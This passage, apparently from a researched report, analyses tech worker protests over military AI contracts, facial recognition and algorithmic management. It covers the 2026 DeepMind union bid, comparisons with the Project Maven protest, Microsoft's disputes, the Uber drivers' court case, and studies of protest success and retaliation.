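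Others at DeepMind in London tried to form a union. In May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members there had backed a bid for recognition. Only CWU members voted, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The organisers wanted Google to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. On 20 May Google declined to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

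The talks failed. On 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body for disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A CWU official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

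As of 1 December, the ballot on union recognition had not been held. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says it would cover 1,200 staff, while earlier reports gave a figure of about 1,000. Google would have to respect the result, but DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies people work on. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan wanted outside arbitrators for disputes about harm, and the committee is independent of Google. But if DeepMind's argument holds, the staff could win recognition and still have no right to negotiate over military work.

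### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures against the contract | 4,000 to 5,000 | About 1,000 by early May |
| Value of the contract | $9 million | Undisclosed |
| Other suppliers | Amazon and Microsoft, which took over the work | Seven other companies with agreements |
| Government pressure | None that Boag and colleagues describe | Punishment of Anthropic for refusing similar terms |
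| Google's decision | Not to renew | To sign |

The protest of 2026 was much smaller. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees in 2025, so a thousand signatures amount to about 0.5% of the workforce. The four thousand signatures in 2018 amounted to more than 2%, because Alphabet had far fewer employees then. But the counts also depend on awareness, and many employees in 2026 did not know about the agreement.

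Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, added that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs explain less at DeepMind, the centre of the opposition. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had none in years and that it worries about losing researchers who are hard to replace.

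Google gave up Maven even though Amazon and Microsoft were ready to take it, so competition from other suppliers distinguishes the two years less clearly than the table suggests. By 2026, most of Google's main competitors had accepted similar terms, and refusing would have made it an exception. Google's executives may have reasoned this way, but they have not publicly confirmed it.

The case for government pressure is similar. The government's treatment of Anthropic is documented, and it showed every other supplier what might happen if they refused, but the claim that it persuaded Google to sign is an inference. It also cannot explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge, because Google did that a year before Anthropic's dispute. The timing suggests that managers had already decided to do more military work and that the 2026 protest came too late to change their minds. In 2018 they had not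 yet committed themselves, and a $9 million contract was easy to give up. Nobody can judge whether the 2026 agreement would be as easy to give up without knowing what it is worth.

OpenAI's experience suggests that protest could still work. Altman promised changes after employees objected, customers left and the press covered the deal heavily. Google's agreement drew less attention, even inside the company. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees had always had only indirect leverage, which came from making a controversial project too damaging to continue. If so, signing the agreement quietly probably helped Google as much as the weaker job market did.

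### Whether staff should influence defence work

A common objection to such protests is that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself. Altman made a version of this argument in March 2026, apparently with Anthropic in mind, when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, Nolan reported. He was speaking of companies, but the argument also applies to their employees, who are also unelected. If a few thousand engineers can withhold a technology from the military, they have more influence over defence than other citizens do.

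The protesters mainly reply that the law does not yet cover what AI makes possible, so a promise of lawful use does little to address their concerns. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. The DeepMind researcher she interviewed accepted that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but he worried that the contracts would set terms for more capable systems and that those terms would be hard to tighten later. A defender of Altman's position could answer that closing gaps in the law is a job for Congress. That would not address Kalinowski's complaint, because she asked only for more deliberation before her company crossed such lines.

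Elected politicians were divided. Some members of Congress called on the government to back down from its fight with Anthropic, and Senator Warren's office, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), raised the question of what Congress and the public would learn about how the military uses these tools. Refusing a contract also does not usually stop a government from getting what it wants, as Maven's continuation shows.

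The force of Altman's objection depends on what the workers ask for. The DeepMind organisers want an individual right to refuse a project, which leaves the employer free to assign someone else and the government free to buy. If one company declines a contract, its competitors can still bid. "We Will Not Be Divided" went further by calling for rival companies to hold out together, so that none of them would provide the Pentagon with the uses the signatories opposed. Altman's objection is strongest against that demand, although the signatories asked for two limits, not an end to military sales.

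The objection is weaker for staff outside the country whose government is buying. Liguori is an Italian living in London, and the contracts she opposed were with the United States and Israel. She could not vote in either country, so she was not overriding a government she had helped elect.

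## What other protests achieved, and what later studies found

Few other protests in the chapter's table had as clear an effect as the campaign against Project Maven. Some failed outright, and when a company did change course, it was usually also under pressure from other sources.

### Facial recognition and the police

On 8 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, 250 Microsoft employees signed an email to the company's leaders about the Seattle police. Many of them lived in Capitol Hill, a centre of the local protests, CBS News reported. According to Collective Action in Tech, they asked Microsoft to condemn the use of tear gas and rubber bullets, cancel its contracts with the police, support defunding the force and sign a petition for the mayor's resignation. The signatories did not necessarily agree with every request.

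Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that Microsoft ignored the demand about the Seattle contract. On 11 June, three days after the email, Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that the company was banning police use of the software. Fortune (2020) reported that the ban would last until the government regulated the technology. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan wrongly date the ban to the month after the demand and suggest that it was broader than it was.

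The three-day gap is weak evidence that the email had an effect, because IBM and Amazon had already acted. Google had stopped offering off-the-shelf facial recognition in 2018. Microsoft was catching up with its competitors during a national crisis over policing, and it would have had good reason to do so without hearing from its staff.

Amazon's employees had made a similar demand two years earlier. Boag and colleagues trace the campaign to October 2016, when academics warned that the police could use facial recognition to watch more than 100 million Americans. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that computer vision models performed worse on women and on people with dark skin. That May, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition of civil rights groups called on Amazon to stop letting governments use its system, Rekognition. In June, 500 Amazon employees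 cited the ACLU's work in an open letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

Amazon kept selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to police for two years after employees objected in a letter. In June 2020, after tens of millions of people had joined the George Floyd protests and IBM had left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use for a year. It made the suspension indefinite in May 2021. The chapter's table omits the employees' letter but includes one that 45 researchers sent to Amazon in March 2019.

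The staff letters were not enough by themselves. They may still have helped, since Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and activism had made suspending sales the "safe" choice by the time the protests began. But their timeline includes no staff protest over facial recognition at IBM, which acted first, so a company could evidently reach the same decision without one.

### Microsoft's military contracts

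In October 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. Microsoft bid anyway, and its president, Brad Smith, wrote that it would keep supplying the US military, though staff who objected could seek other work within the company. Microsoft won the contract a year later. Amazon, which had also bid, sued, alleging that President Trump had interfered in the award. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, saying that it no longer met the military's needs, and in December 2022 it split a replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

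The second dispute was over IVAS, a headset that displays information in a soldier's field of view. In February 2019, 290 employees, about 0.2% of Microsoft's workforce, demanded that the company cancel its $479 million IVAS contract with the US Army. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied within days that Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected governments. In 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to about $22 billion. Soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and in February 2025 Microsoft announced that Anduril, a defence company, would take over the programme. Microsoft stayed on as the programme's cloud supplier.

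There is no sign that the employees' objections affected the outcome of either contract, although both protests might look successful if judged only by whether the contracts survived. JEDI ended after a long legal fight with a competitor, and Microsoft handed off IVAS six years after the letter, following persistent technical trouble.

Staff had more influence on a decision about Israel in 2025, though perhaps not mainly through protest. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, had campaigned for more than a year for Microsoft to end its business with the Israeli military. In May Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls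 on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

The press investigation was the immediate cause. Microsoft had resisted the campaign until then, and it met only a small part of the demand, since its other contracts with Israel continued. But the journalists had relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. The chapter's archive includes only collective action, so it would record the campaign but not the leaks. The campaign may also have made the story more damaging, since Microsoft could hardly claim that nobody had warned it.

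### The Uber drivers in court

In October 2020, British drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The drivers had collected more than a thousand cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed, allegedly by algorithm. They had less bargaining power than any Microsoft engineer, but they won a ruling that clearly resulted from their own action.

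An Amsterdam court largely rejected the claim about automated dismissal in March 2021, accepting that Uber's staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the court of appeal mostly sided with the drivers. It found that the human involvement Uber described had been little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain how it had reached its decisions. Later that year a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

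The rulings covered only a few drivers, and a right to an explanation is weaker than a right to the job. The result also depended on an existing law. The drivers' numbers mattered less than they would in a strike, because a single driver could have brought the same claim. But organising helped them find cases and sustain a long dispute. Still, it is easier to establish what caused the outcome here than at Microsoft, because judges have to give reasons for their decisions and managers seldom do.

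In *No Simple Fix* (2024), Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined whether this pattern holds more widely, this time measuring outcomes, which their chapter did not do. They reviewed 577 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and kept 71 from 2008 to 2023 in which an AI system harmed people who worked for the organisation using it or earned their living through its platform. They counted a harm as fixed if the organisation corrected the system, stopped using it or compensated the workers. If they found no evidence of a fix, they assumed there was none.

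They then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that searches a small set of cases for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany a result. The combinations below concern algorithms that manage people, for example by rating or dismissing them. The counts follow from the study's published rates and lists of incidents.

| Workers | What they did | Harms fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise and a strong position in the labour market | Complained internally | 3 of 3 |
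| No expertise in the matter | Went to court or a regulator | 7 of 9 |
| No expertise in the matter | Protested collectively | 2 of 3 |

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan conclude that powerful workers can get harms fixed through internal channels, while less powerful workers need the law or a protest. The numbers are too small to rank the methods, since one more successful protest would have put collective action ahead of the courts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also acknowledge that internal complaints seem more successful than they are, because companies have reason to publicise the ones they resolved and workers whose complaints fail often turn to another method.

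Some workers in the second and third groups were in a strong position. They include schoolteachers in Houston who sued over an algorithm that rated them, and medical residents at Stanford who wrote an open letter after an algorithm gave them only 7 of 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses. Both had specialised training and were hard to replace. The study counted them as lacking expertise only because the harm fell outside their profession.

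Some of the study's figures conflict. The success rate for legal action is 86% in the text but 78% in the table. According to the summary statistics, employers fixed 26% of all harms, but the detailed results imply they fixed 33 of the 71, or 46%, which fits much better with the separate rates for each type of harm.

Some algorithms did a human's job badly, such as one that chose a photograph of the wrong person for a news article. A less expected result is that employers often fixed these harms when the workers did nothing, probably because the public could see the mistakes and complained. Protest may therefore matter most where only the workers can see the harm. The study cannot show whether this holds for weapons or surveillance, because it left out harms to people other than workers.

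### Scarce skills and costly demands

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, offered an early explanation for why designers and researchers had succeeded. Companies needed their skills and could not easily replace them, and these workers shared a culture because they attended the same conferences and read the same papers. Estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and some with little experience earned $300,000 or more a year. Belfield opened by quoting Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

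Large technology companies also sell to the public, so they are more sensitive to bad publicity than a firm such as Palantir, which depends on a few big clients. But Belfield also listed factors that weaken workers' position, including the lack of unions and the non-disclosure agreements that keep many workers quiet even after they leave.

The explanation is plausible, but Belfield did not test it. Belfield chose the examples to illustrate recent activism, and most ended well for the activists. One, also listed in the chapter's table, was the 2018 boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Fifty researchers refused to work with the institute, which soon stated that it would not develop autonomous weapons. Scarce skills alone cannot explain why some protests succeed and others fail, because Microsoft's engineers were just as scarce when their protest against IVAS failed.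 Belfield also warned that the advantage might not last as universities trained more specialists, who might not share the older group's outlook.

Boag and colleagues criticised Belfield for relying on a handful of famous cases. They took the archive's 139 entries tagged "ethics", up to 2021, and split those that combined several tactics, which gave them 150 actions. These included 73 letters and petitions, 13 rallies or similar gatherings, 11 protest strikes and nine alternative institutions such as unions.

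Nedzhvetskaya and Tan took their explanation of why protests succeed from Jane McAlevey, a labour organiser and scholar, who argued that the more a concession costs an employer, the more power workers need to win it. Janitors could win an inexpensive concession with a vocal minority, while nurses who want a hospital to hire many more staff may have to strike. On this view, a petition can succeed if the company loses little by agreeing, but it will probably fail to stop a contract that managers consider essential.

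In several of the cases, agreeing to the protesters' demands meant giving up relatively little. The Korean institute promised not to build weapons it may never have planned to build. In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States, which nobody had yet ordered. Companies including Facebook, Apple and Google then made similar commitments. Project Maven was worth far less than JEDI or IVAS.

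But it is hard to judge in advance how much a company would lose by conceding. Maven was a small contract that could have led to much larger ones, so someone trying to predict Google's decision in early 2018 could have argued either way. Boag and colleagues recorded what kind of action workers took but not whether it worked, so their count shows how much workers relied on letters, not whether strikes would have achieved more. Even if strikes did succeed more often, that might be because workers strike mainly when they already expect to win.

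### Are successes becoming rarer?

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, argues that they are. Abdalla searched American newspapers for reports of actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, reading the titles of 11,859 articles and then the full text of about 1,200. The search ran to March 2025 and found 153 actions. Unlike the archive, it includes actions people took alone, such as resigning or leaking.

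Anonymous leaks to the press made up 22% of the actions, the same share as petitions and other quiet internal protests, and lawsuits made up 16%. The most common cause was the workers' own conditions, at 28%. Protests over war and over Palestinians together accounted for 14%. Reported actions at both companies peaked in the late 2010s and then declined.

Abdalla says recent protests have achieved less because companies retaliate more often and sign contracts that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers. Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract that Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend, shows how this could work. Under such a contract, even managers who wanted to give in would face a penalty or a lawsuit.

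The contract clauses explain individual cases well, but the newspaper data do not establish the trend. Abdalla counted actions rather than their results, and gives no success rates for earlier and later years. The claim rests on comparing well-known victories, such as Maven and the cancellation of Dragonfly, Google's planned censored search engine for China, with later campaigns that failed. Fewer reported actions could also mean that newspapers had lost interest, as Abdalla acknowledges, or that workers were putting their effort into unions. Abdalla favours more disruptive tactics, and the finding that milder ones no longer work supports that position.

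Research by Tan and colleagues gives some support to the idea that workers moved towards unions and disputes over their own conditions. They found that when workers at a company protested over a social issue, labour activism there became more likely six months to a year later. They think protesting together builds trust among workers and brings them into conflict with management, and that both make them more willing to organise over pay and conditions.

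Of the four designs, this one gives the strongest evidence of cause, because it uses regression and establishes which kind of protest came first. It still cannot rule out a common cause. A badly run company, for example, might provoke a protest about its products one year and another about pay the next. The result also concerns whether workers act again, not whether managers give in. But if Tan and colleagues are right, a failed petition may have effects that a study would miss if it looked only at whether the immediate demand was met.

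### Retaliation

Companies began punishing organisers well before 2020. The chapter mentions Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who faced retaliation at Google after criticising it publicly. In April 2020 Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had criticised its handling of COVID-19 and its environmental record, including its sale of AI to oil companies. They alleged retaliation, and Amazon settled for an undisclosed sum, according to Boag and colleagues. Google fired three employees who had campaigned against its contracts with the US border agency. OnLabor reported that the acting head of the National Labor Relations Board concluded the company had "arguably violated" labour law.

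Retaliation is difficult to prove because employers usually give another reason. When Netflix dismissed an employee who had helped organise a walkout, it said it suspected the person of leaking figures to the press. US law also protects workers more clearly when they act together over their own conditions than when they object to what their company sells. Employers may therefore find it easier to fire protesters who claim a right to be heard because they built a product than those who say the product harms them at work.

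More recent dismissals have come in larger groups. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud work for Israel. In 2025 Microsoft fired Joe Lopez, an engineer who interrupted Nadella's keynote over the company's work with Israel. That August it fired several more employees after protests at its headquarters, including a sit-in inside Smith's office. A month later it restricted the services it provided to the Israeli unit, so a company can punish protesters and still concede part of what they want.

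Sum, Konvicka and colleagues write in *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) that retaliation has become increasingly common. They interviewed 44 labour organisers in the American technology industry, but this claim comes from their review of earlier work. None of these studies compares the number of dismissals with the number of protests, which would be necessary to show that the risk has risen. Interviews with organisers also leave out anyone who did not organise because of the risk. Sum and colleagues note that employees on H-1B visas have particular reason to stay silent, because their right to remain in the country depends on their employer.
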